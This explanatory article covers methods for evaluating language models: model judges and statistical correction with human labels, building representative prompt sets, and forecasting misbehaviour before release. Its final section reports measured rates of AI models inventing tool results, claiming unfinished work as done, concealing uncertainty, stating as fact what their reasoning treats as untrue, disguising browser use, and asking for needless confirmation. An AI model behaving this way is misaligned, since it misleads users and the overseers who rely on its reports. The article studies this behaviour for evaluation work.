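*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with most of the researchers' labels but found none of the errors. The researchers checked its verdicts on whether 105 responses from recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, described their material faithfully. The judge called every response faithful, so it matched the researchers' labels in 102 cases, or 97%, and missed all three inaccurate responses. Its kappa was 0, the same as for a program that always prints "faithful".

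A judge that finds some errors can agree closely with human labels and still rank models wrongly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that a judge with agreement r can misstate a model's average score by up to 1 − r in either direction. At 85% agreement, one model's score could be 15 points too high and another's 15 points too low, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the true scores differ by more than 30 points. To guarantee the right order for a gap of 1.9 points, like the one between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on GDPval, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on both models.

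In the worst case, a judge that is less accurate than the models it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose it marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets those 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks each extra correct answer wrong because it differs from the judge's own. When the judge and a model are both wrong, they give the same answer, so the judge marks the model right. Model A therefore scores 95 instead of 85, and model B scores 85 instead of 95.

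Dorner and colleagues found a milder version on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They graded the ten best models of July 2024 against Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were correct, and their ranking changed considerably.

They also simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its errors at random. It ranked the models almost perfectly, because errors that affect all models equally don't change their order.

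### Correcting a judge with human labels

An evaluator doesn't have to identify each bias to remove its effect on the average score. Prediction-powered inference, a method that statisticians introduced under that name in 2023, combines many judge scores with a few human labels:

estimate = (1/N) Σ gⱼ + (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − gᵢ)

In this formula, g is the judge's score for an output and h is the human label, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. The first average covers N outputs that only the judge has scored. The second covers n other outputs, drawn at random, that both the judge and a person have scored. The second average corrects for the judge's estimated error, so the final estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor.

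Suppose 70% of a model's outputs are good, and the judge is right on 90% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. In a typical sample of 100 outputs, the counts would be:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Person passes** | 63 | 7 |
| **Person fails** | 9 | 21 |

The judge and the person agree on 63 + 21 = 84 of the 100 outputs. The judge passes 72% of the sample and would pass about 72% of a much larger set. The person passes 7 outputs that the judge fails and fails 9 that the judge passes, so the average difference between human label and judge score is (7 − 9)/100 = −0.02. Adding this difference to the judge's pass rate gives an estimated human pass rate of 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70 for the larger set.

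A real sample would be less typical. With 100 human labels and no judge, the standard error is 4.6 points. Adding a very large number of judge scores, with the correction, lowers it to 4.0 points, about what 132 human labels would give without a judge.

The evaluator can do better by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = (1/n) Σ hᵢ + λ [(1/N) Σ gⱼ − (1/n) Σ gᵢ]

This estimate starts from the average human label and adjusts it if the judge scores the labelled sample higher or lower than the larger set of outputs. A weight λ of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The best value here is 0.625. If people passed 74% of the labelled outputs, and the judge passed 78% of those but 72% of the larger set, the estimate would be 0.74 + 0.625 × (0.72 − 0.78), or about 0.70.

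With the best weight, the gain from using the judge is at most

gain = 1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between human labels and judge scores across outputs. In this example ρ² is 0.375, so the gain is 1/(1 − 0.375) = 1.6 and 100 human labels do the work of 160. The standard error falls to 3.6 points. Scoring millions more outputs with the judge would not reduce it any further, because the remaining error comes from the small human-labelled sample.

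The same judge becomes less useful as the model improves, even though agreement rises:

| Model's true score | Agreement | Gain | 100 labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 1.60 | 160 |
| 90% | 88% | 1.32 | 132 |
| 95% | 89% | 1.18 | 118 |

When most outputs are good, the judge passes most of them and is usually right. But most of the outputs it fails are also good, so its scores are little help in finding the bad ones. In the extreme case, the judge that called every response faithful had 97% agreement but saved no human labels. A strict prompt that turns nearly every comparison into a tie would have a similar effect.

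The evaluator also needs new human labels for each new model, because the judge's bias may differ from one model to the next.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed (a gain of 2) if its agreement with the human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model it evaluates. Evaluators often face this situation when a new model is better than the available judges.

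For example, suppose 95 of 100 outputs are good and the judge agrees with people on 95 of the 100. It then makes five errors, as many as there are bad outputs. At best, it fails all five bad outputs and also five good ones, so half of the outputs it fails are good. In that case, the squared correlation is 0.47 and the gain is 1.9.

The proof assumes that the person and the judge each give a pass or a fail, that the outputs are random samples, and that the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. It also treats the judge as a black box and doesn't use the prompts' content. Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, but only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method.

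Comparing the judge's agreement rate with the model's score makes sense when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. In the example with a 70% score and 84% agreement, the judge is more accurate than the model by this comparison, so the theorem doesn't apply, though the gain of 1.6 is still below 2.

Dorner and colleagues measured the correlation between judges' scores and the true scores on three benchmarks and calculated the best possible gain. With pass/fail scores on MMLU, the gain stayed below 2 except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates,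 not on how capable the models are.

### Ways round the limit

The limit rises when judging is easier than doing the task. Dorner and colleagues showed that the maximum gain is 4 if the judge makes half as many errors as the model, and 20 if it makes a tenth as many. Detailed rubrics can make judging this much easier. In the MKA benchmark, a judge agreed with experts on 96.2% of the criteria. If a model met 60% of them and the judge erred equally often on met and unmet ones, the gain would be about 6.6. But the human labels would then measure only what the rubric covers.

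Weaker models are also easier to judge. Companies often use a small model where a leading one would be too expensive, and a strong judge may make far fewer errors than the small model does. Using a model as a judge therefore saves the most human labels when the model being evaluated is well behind the frontier.

A third option is to choose more carefully which outputs people label. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends having the judge rate everything and people rate a subset, with more human ratings for the kinds of output where the judge's scores predict them less accurately. Suppose half of a model's outputs are code and half are advice, and predictions from the judge's scores typically differ from the human labels by 0.2 for code and 0.5 for advice. With 140 human labels, the best split is 40 for code and 100 for advice, which is as accurate as about 166 labels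 split evenly.

Dividing outputs into groups can also reveal areas where the judge is much better than the model, but Dorner and colleagues found few such areas when they divided MMLU into its 57 subjects. The gain exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, and in none when GPT-4 judged Claude.

### Noise in the human labels

People were correcting automatic scores with human labels before models were used as judges. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied essentially the same method to ROUGE and similar metrics. They collected 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions, and found that using the metrics reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%.

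Weak metrics were only part of the reason. Chaganty and colleagues showed that noise in individual human judgments also limits the gain:

gain = (1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ)

Here γ is the variance from rater noise divided by the variance between outputs, and ρ is the metric's correlation with the average opinion of many raters, so a single rater's noise doesn't lower ρ. Without noise, γ is 0 and the formula reduces to 1/(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of about 0.71 would halve the number of labels needed. With noise, even a metric that perfectly predicted average opinion would have a gain of only (1 + γ)/γ.

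GDPval's experts disagreed 29% of the time, which on the earlier assumptions gives a γ of 0.145/0.105, or about 1.4. Even with a perfect judge, the maximum gain is then about 1.7, so an evaluation with 1,980 expert comparisons, each on a different task, would still need about 1,150. OpenAI's trained judge would save fewer comparisons than a perfect one.

Reducing rater noise therefore makes a judge more useful. When Chaganty and colleagues had workers edit summaries instead of rating their overall quality, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. But editing cost about $0.40 per summary, compared with $0.15 for rating. The number of edits is also a different measure of quality from an overall rating.

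Model judges have improved on the savings reported in 2018. Dorner and colleagues reviewed several studies that applied prediction-powered inference with modern judges. The gains rarely exceeded 1.5, which means a third fewer human labels, and were always below 2.

### New estimators in 2026

Some newer methods accept a little bias in exchange for less random error, so the factor-of-two theorem doesn't cover them. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the model's failure rate together with two properties of the judge: how often it catches bad outputs and how often it fails good ones. The method has three steps:

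1. People label a small sample, and the judge scores both that sample and a much larger one.
2. A program uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two rates. If the judge caught 21 of 30 bad outputs, the range for its catch rate would be roughly 0.6 to 0.78.
3. The program finds the failure rate that best fits all the data while keeping the judge's rates within those ranges.

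The ranges prevent a small, unlucky sample from producing implausible results. Shen and colleagues report up to about 9% lower mean squared error than other methods that treat all outputs as one group. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence had up to about 30% lower error than the strongest alternative. If all the error were random, a 30% reduction would be equivalent to adding about 43% more human labels. Combined with a 1.5-fold gain from earlier methods, 100 labels would then give the same accuracy as about 214 labels without any of these methods.

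That is a best case, and the advantage is largest when there are few human labels. The bias also matters when ranking models with similar scores. If the true rates lie outside the ranges, the estimate may be too high for one model and too low for another, which is the error the human labels were meant to correct.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. Suppose the limit is 20%, and the judge catches 70% of bad outputs and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. The judge would then fail 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22% of outputs from a model exactly at the limit, so the test compares the share of outputs the judge fails with 22% instead of 20%.

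In practice the evaluator has to estimate the judge's two rates. Among 100 human-labelled outputs from this model, only about 20 would be bad, so the estimated catch rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The test allows for this uncertainty, which makes it harder for a good model to pass. In simulations, every practical method did worse than an ideal version given the judge's true error rates. Feng and colleagues' test was also less powerful than variants of prediction-powered inference, but it shows the evaluator what kinds of errors the judge makes.

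*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to rankings in which the evaluator chooses the next pair of models based on earlier results. The evaluator can then collect more human labels for pairs that are hard to separate and still calculate valid confidence intervals.

These methods get more from each human label, but the reported improvements are too small to cut the number of labels a frontier evaluation needs by a factor of ten. With ordinary prediction-powered inference, a tenfold reduction would require a squared correlation of 0.9 between judge scores and human labels. In the example with 84% agreement, the squared correlation was 0.375.

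## Building prompt sets that imitate what users ask

Better judges and more human labels improve only the accuracy of s, the score of each answer. The average score also depends on D, the prompt distribution. If the test prompts differ from what users ask, the evaluator can judge every answer correctly and still recommend the wrong model.

### What researchers test and what users ask

Many standard research tasks ask for a label. Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (*ChatGPT*, 2023) tested an early version of ChatGPT on 25 standard tasks. Most were of this kind, such as deciding whether a text message is spam, whether a tweet is sarcastic, or which of 28 categories of emotion a Reddit comment expresses. ChatGPT did worse than the best specialised systems on every task, by about 25% on average, and the gap was largest on tasks that were also hard for those systems.

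The result shows that a system trained on a dataset's own examples reproduces that dataset's labels better than a general model that has seen few or none of them. This matters to a company that wants to sort a million reviews. The result doesn't measure how well a model drafts text or gives advice, because a system built only to detect sarcasm can't write an email, and Kocoń and colleagues deliberately ignored how good ChatGPT's writing was for a reader.

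Part of the gap may also come from the labels. People disagree about the emotion in a comment, and a trained system can learn the habits of the people who labelled its dataset. When the researchers showed ChatGPT a few texts that one person had labelled, it predicted that person's other labels significantly better.

Even before ChatGPT, there was evidence that users mostly wanted models for things other than typical research tasks. Kocoń and colleagues cite a finding from the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Research tasks such as classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' use of OpenAI's models through the company's programming interface (API).

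In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. According to a summary by United Nations University, practical guidance accounted for about 29%, and tutoring for about 10% of all messages. Computer programming accounted for only 4.2%. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%.

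The same three topics still led in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), but messages about images and other media had reached 7.8%. People were more than twice as likely at work as outside it to ask ChatGPT to produce something, such as a text or an analysis.

These figures come from OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026 and covers only accounts that individuals manage. It leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. Requests also differ between products. Anthropic (2026) found that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer website.

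Users also word the same request in many ways, while a benchmark usually has one wording per question. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had a model write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and tested 34 models on them. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. A single wording may therefore be enough to choose between models, but it overestimates how often they will be right. The estimate is probably still too high after paraphrasing, because these paraphrases kept each question's full meaning, whereas users often leave out details.

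### Prompts that researchers write

Researchers can imagine what users might want and write the prompts themselves. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) did this in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, published that December, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old. They had trained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on instructions it had generated itself. They first tested the trained model on 119 research tasks, but considered such tasks skewed towards classification, so some of the team wrote another 252 instructions.

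They began by listing areas where a language model might be useful, including email, social media, entertainment and programming. For each area they wrote instructions, adding any text the model would need and an example of a good answer. They varied the length and format. One instruction asks for a plan for a road trip from San Diego to Los Angeles, another for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and another for a translation of a logical formula into English.

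Few crowdworkers could judge the translation of a logical formula, so two of the authors rated the answers. They used four levels, from "valid and satisfying" to irrelevant or invalid, and did not know which model had written each answer. Their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was about 0.57 on the four levels and 0.75 on whether an answer was acceptable. The published scores come from only one rater, but the other's ratings showed the same trends.

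The models ranked differently on the research test than on the 252 new instructions. On the research test, a version of GPT-3 trained on a large collection of research tasks scored 49.5, while a version trained on instructions it had generated itself scored 39.9. On the new instructions, the second version did much better than the first and came within 5 percentage points of an InstructGPT model in its share of acceptable answers. Scores on the research test levelled off after a few hundred training instructions, while scores on the new set kept improving until about 16,000.

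However, the version trained on research tasks had an advantage on the research test, because its training tasks were in the same style. That test was also scored by word overlap instead of by people. The new set may have favoured the other version, because the same team designed the training method, wrote the test and graded the answers. The method starts from 175 instructions written by the team and their labmates, which are more like the 252 test instructions than like the research tasks. The reversal is good evidence that the choice of prompts can change a ranking, but it doesn't show that the 252 instructions give the right one.

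The set reflects a few researchers' guesses about how people would use language models. Each instruction counts equally, so translating a logical formula has as much weight as planning a trip. Asking people in other jobs to write prompts reduces the guesswork. For example, professionals based GDPval's tasks on their own work.

Another approach is to choose the categories first and then collect prompts for each. Lyu and colleagues collected more than 100 human-written prompts for each of 11 kinds of task, because a few kinds dominate logs of real use. They note that the smallest category in WildBench, a test built from such logs, has only 16 prompts. At a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points with 16 prompts and 5 points with 100. Filling the categories evenly helps developers find which skills a model lacks, but an unweighted average over them doesn't reflect how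 often users ask for each kind of task.

Developers may also choose tasks for their commercial value. Bytedance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports results on six internal benchmarks modelled on business uses such as customer support and education. Seed1.8 ranked first of five models on the customer support and education benchmarks and behind at least one competitor on the other four. Outsiders can't check how closely the internal prompts match real customers' requests. Two of the six benchmarks cover identifying what a customer intends and extracting facts from documents. These are close to traditional research tasks, so a prompt set with no classification tasks would misrepresent how some businesses use models.

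### Prompts taken from conversations

A company with a released model can sample prompts from its logs. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, using prompts that customers had sent through its API. Those customers were already building things with language models in the early 2020s, and they were a much narrower group than ChatGPT's users today. OpenAI also kept the data private, and Wang and colleagues complained that this made it hard for others to study the data's role in the model's success.

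Researchers without their own product need public logs of user conversations. The Allen Institute for AI collected one of the largest, WildChat, by offering free access to a chatbot in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 3.2 million conversations that excludes those classed as toxic.

WildChat represents people who found a free chatbot and were willing to share what they typed. Someone who needed to summarise a confidential contract would probably have used a different tool. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that public datasets skew towards more casual use.

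Raw logs also contain many prompts that are repetitive, impossible to check or so easy that every good model answers them well. Evaluators therefore tend to keep the harder ones. Arena-Hard consists of 500 challenging prompts, mainly from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. WildBench consists of challenging tasks from WildChat and, unlike Arena-Hard, includes conversations with several turns.

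Prosa, a test made from Brazilian users' conversations in WildChat, shows how much a filter can remove:

| Step | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| WildChat | 3.2 million |
| Keep Portuguese conversations from Brazil with at most five turns, one per IP address, and no redacted details | 3,889 |
| Keep those between 50 and 8,192 tokens long | 2,537 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,097 |
| Keep those that at least one of two models rates as medium difficulty or harder | 1,420 |
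| Remove those without a recognisable topic | 1,399 |
| Remove those without a clear request | 1,355 |
| Take a random sample | 1,000 |

The first step selects Brazilians, but it also changes the mix of requests. Keeping one conversation per IP address stops a few heavy users from dominating, but the set then no longer reflects how often each kind of request occurs. Dropping every conversation with redacted details protects privacy, but it probably removes many job applications, complaints and medical questions, since people often include personal details in them.

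The difficulty filter removed 677 of 2,097 conversations, or 32%. Suppose a model gives good answers to 95% of these easier prompts and 70% of the others. Its score on all of them would be

0.32 × 0.95 + 0.68 × 0.70 = 0.78

but the filtered set would give it 0.70. A reader who took this as the share of users who get a good answer would be too pessimistic.

The filter is more useful for comparing models. If a second model also gets 95% on the easier prompts but 75% on the others, the gap between the models is 5 points on the filtered set and 3.4 points on the full set. Detecting the smaller gap would take about 75% more judgments. But the filter could hide a real difference, for example if one model overcomplicates simple requests.

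Malaquias Junior and colleagues made a similar choice in the scoring. GPT-5.2 wrote about 13 yes-or-no criteria for each conversation, and the team then removed unhelpful ones, such as those that all 16 tested models met. This and other filters removed 35% of the criteria and widened the average gap between neighbouring models from 2.22 to 3.26 points. The models themselves had not changed, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how much difference a user would notice.

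Three model judges ranked all 16 models in the same order when they used the filtered criteria, but they agreed on only 7 of the 16 ranks when they gave each answer a single grade from 1 to 10. Testing another model costs about $2.10. The team chose the filters using results from the same 16 models, which may have helped the judges agree, although they already agreed on 14 ranks before filtering. Brazilian users might still rank the models differently.

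The final set includes conversations from all five regions of Brazil, and 51% of them have more than one turn. This is an improvement on translated exam questions. But according to OpenAI, more than one in ten messages that Brazilians send to ChatGPT involve images or other media, and a set of text conversations can't represent those messages.

English-language prompt sets have the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

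### Cases that users rarely raise

A random sample of conversations will usually miss rare but dangerous requests. If one message in 10,000 describes a certain kind of medical emergency, a sample of 1,000 messages has about a 10% chance of including at least one. But according to United Nations University, ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so about 250,000 of them would describe that emergency.

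Experts can write prompts for such cases. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how Forum AI, which builds automated judges based on expert standards, does this for questions about news and politics. It combines prompts from three sources:

- Real questions come from forums and social media, with little editing, so the set keeps their messy phrasing and unclear intent.
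- Experts write prompts with misleading premises, unusual cases and other difficulties that ordinary users seldom raise.
- Synthetic prompts fill the remaining gaps. Some are companions to existing prompts, with the same question framed from the opposite political side, so that evaluators can compare a model's two answers.

Forum AI classifies each prompt by policy area, type of task and complexity to find missing combinations. The resulting prompt set covers more ground than a random sample, but a model's average score on it mixes common questions with traps that experts wrote deliberately. If a model handles 90% of the common questions and 50% of the traps, its average could be anywhere between 50% and 90%, depending on the share of traps. It makes more sense to report the two groups separately.

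Forum posts also differ from what people type into a chatbot. A *Harvard Business Review* article based on posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. But when Chatterji and colleagues classified ChatGPT conversations, self-expression made up only a small share of them. People may be more likely to write publicly about using a chatbot for comfort than about asking it for a recipe.

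A prompt set based on the public version of WildChat also lacks toxic conversations, so evaluators who want to know how a model responds to abuse or threats have to get those prompts elsewhere.

### Weighting prompts by use

Suppose model A scores 0.60 on writing and 0.40 on coding, and model B scores 0.50 on writing and 0.60 on coding. If w is the share of writing prompts and the rest are coding, their overall scores are

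A = 0.60w + 0.40(1 − w)

B = 0.50w + 0.60(1 − w)

The order depends on w:

| Prompt set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% coding, 30% writing | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 35% coding, 65% writing | 0.530 | 0.535 |
| 20% coding, 80% writing | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The two models tie when writing is two-thirds of the set. Near that point, a small change in the mix can reverse the ranking. If one model were better at both writing and coding, no choice of w could reverse the order, so the weights matter most when models have different strengths.

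An evaluator doesn't have to collect prompts in the same proportions as users send them. It is enough to score each category separately and then multiply each score by that category's share of use. Suppose the evaluator can afford 400 prompts and treats model A's scores as pass rates. The standard errors, in percentage points, would be:

| Prompts collected | If users send 80% writing | If users send 70% coding |
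|---|---|---|
| 200 writing, 200 coding | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 320 writing, 80 coding | 2.4 | 3.9 |

Matching the mix of prompts exactly to the first group of users makes their score slightly more precise but leaves too few coding prompts for the second group. Splitting the prompts evenly across categories works reasonably well for both. If the evaluator publishes scores by category, a law firm and a software company can each apply their own weights to the same results.

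The weights also depend on what the evaluator counts. Suppose 99 people each ask for one piece of writing and one programmer sends 101 coding requests. Coding then makes up just over half of the messages, but only 1% of the users asked for it. Anthropic describes a similar difficulty with its coding agent, Claude Code, which splits a job into smaller calls to the model. Anthropic's classifier labels these calls as separate tasks, so coding looks more common than it would if the evaluator counted finished jobs.

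Weighting by number of messages also treats a request for a joke and a question about a drug dose as equally important. An evaluator can give the drug question more weight, but the score is then no longer an average over what users ask, and people may reasonably disagree about how much more that question should count.

Weighting the categories correctly doesn't fix unrepresentative prompts within a category. If the coding prompts are all short exercises but users want help with large programs, giving coding its true share of the weight doesn't make the test realistic.

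### Fixed and refreshed sets

A fixed prompt set allows fair comparisons over time but gradually stops matching what people ask. Anthropic found that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% of conversations in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. The trade publication PPC Land reports from the same data that coursework fell from 19% to 12%, while personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up.

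Some of that change was seasonal. Coursework's share fell by 12 percentage points in countries where students were on a break, but by only 5 where term was under way. An evaluator who updated the weights in February would have underweighted coursework for the rest of the school year. Weights based on a full year of data would be more stable but slower to reflect a lasting change.

If the evaluator replaces the whole set each time, a change in a model's score could come from the model or from the prompts. As a compromise, Forum AI aims to keep 65% of the prompts and refresh the rest as the news changes. Suppose a model scores 70% one year and 66% the next. If it still scores 70% on the prompts that stayed the same, it must have scored about 59% on the new ones, so the drop comes from the new prompts and not from a general decline. Goldfarb and colleagues also fix the core set before each run,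 so nobody can drop prompts after seeing which ones a model failed.

### Public and secret sets

If the prompts are public, other researchers can check them, rerun the test and notice mistakes, but developers can also train on them, sometimes by accident. Lyu and colleagues cite a finding that LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations, contains a significant part of AlpacaEval, a popular test. Presumably people had pasted the test's prompts into a chatbot to see how it would respond. A developer who trains a model on those conversations to make it better at real requests also trains it on part of the test.

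Learning answers to some of the test prompts can raise a model's score enough to change a close ranking. If a model would normally pass 70% of prompts but has learned good answers to a tenth of them, it will score 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 100% = 73%, which puts it ahead of a competitor that passes 72% without having learned any answers.

Lyu and colleagues publish one part of their prompt set for development and keep the part used for the leaderboard hidden. Forum AI publishes its standards and the results of checking its judges, but none of its test prompts. In both cases, outsiders have to trust that the hidden prompts are as representative as the evaluators say. Malaquias Junior and colleagues instead released Prosa's conversations, criteria and code, which makes the test easy to repeat but also easy to train on.

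Test prompts are also hard to keep secret. An evaluator can run a downloadable model on private computers, but to test a model that runs only on a company's servers, the evaluator must send the prompts to that company. A contract may forbid the company to keep them, and replacing some prompts regularly limits the damage if the company keeps them anyway. Prompts copied from public forums may already be in the training data, though they are less useful to a developer who wants to raise a score if the developer doesn't have the criteria for judging the answers.

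### Consent and privacy

The most representative prompts are in companies' private logs, where people have written about their health, their work and their families. Removing names may not protect their privacy, because a detailed account of a dispute at a small firm can identify the people in it. Asking for permission solves the ethical problem but changes the sample, since people who wrote about sensitive matters are likely to refuse more often.

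Companies can release statistics instead of conversations. Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages into topics with an automated process designed to protect privacy, then published each topic's share. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results.

Such statistics can supply the weights for a prompt set but not the prompts themselves. An evaluator could take each topic's share from the company's figures and fill the topics with conversations from people who agreed to share them, or with prompts written for the purpose. This would give the right mix of topics, but people who ask for health advice in WildChat may ask about different problems, and in different words, from people who ask in private. Topic shares alone can't show how large those differences are.

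## How well recorded prompts predict behaviour after release

The most direct way to test recorded prompts is to predict a new model's behaviour from them, release the model, and compare the prediction with what happens. Usually only a developer can do this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did it at OpenAI for several versions of the model behind ChatGPT (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They predicted only how often each version would misbehave, not how useful its answers would be.

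### Replaying old conversations

Their method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest, which leaves a conversation prefix.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
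3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. The team fixes the instructions for a set of model judges, one for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that a judge flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same judges grade real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

A user might ask ChatGPT how to bleed a radiator, read the reply and then ask whether the boiler should be off. If the team samples the second message, the new model receives both questions and the old model's first reply, and answers only the second question. The simulation ends there, so it can't show how the user would have reacted to the new answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

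The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. GPT-5 judges tracked 20 categories. Eleven were mostly kinds of prohibited content, such as hate or sexual material. The other nine mostly concerned the model's conduct, such as claiming to have finished work it had not done. For these nine, the judges could also read the model's written reasoning.

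The sample excluded business accounts, API use, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore describe a large part of ChatGPT's traffic but not all of it.

Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. GPT-5.4 is the stricter test because they publicly registered their forecasts before looking at the results. They registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes.

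### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. OpenAI's existing method was to test each model on challenging prompts, which were real prompts chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. The prompts cover nine of the categories, all prohibited content, so three releases give 27 comparisons between a new model and its predecessor.

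| Actual change in rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

The simulation did much better on large changes, but the two methods disagreed on only five of the 13 large changes, and the simulation was right on all five. Three of the five concerned extremist content. The challenging prompts had not drawn a single unsafe answer of this kind from any model, so they could not predict a change in either direction. The simulation also had little data on extremist content. GPT-5.1's actual rate, 2.0 per 100,000 replies, amounts to about four cases in a sample of some 200,000 conversations.

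For small changes, both methods performed close to chance, and sampling noise probably explains much of this. A behaviour that occurs in 5 of 100,000 replies will appear about ten times in a sample of 200,000, give or take three, so a real change of 10%, or about one occurrence, is too small to distinguish from noise.

The 92% also depends on knowing which changes will turn out to be large, but before the release a developer knows only which changes the simulation predicts to be large. Going by the rounded rates that Williams and colleagues publish, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 comparisons and got the direction right in 10 of those. That is still a good record, and it is closer to what a developer could rely on.

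### Predicting the rates themselves

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across all 20 categories and three releases. The median error was 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be 15 or about 6.7.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and remain so from one model to the next. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2 predicts the published GPT-5.4 rates about as well as the simulation does. The correlation is about 0.87 for that assumption and 0.88 for the simulation, and the median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

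Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates, and the results did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Their scoring rule measures how improbable each forecast made the observed counts, so the same proportional error costs more for a common behaviour than for a rare one. Some of the categories that mattered most, with rates per 100,000 replies, were:

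| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

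The method did best on false claims about tools, in the first row. Their rate tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly, while the previous model's rate did not indicate any increase. The simulation's largest error is in the last row, for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was about 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the rate tripled.

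The overall comparison was close enough that correcting one figure reversed it. The registered figures gave GPT-5.2's rate for the fifth row as 74 instead of 267.7. The simulation did better on average than the previous rates with the wrong figure, though not significantly, and worse with the correct one.

The simulation had lower error than the rates estimated from the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the team does not treat this result as confirmed, because it corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts registered before the release had lower error in seven of nine categories (p = 0.13).

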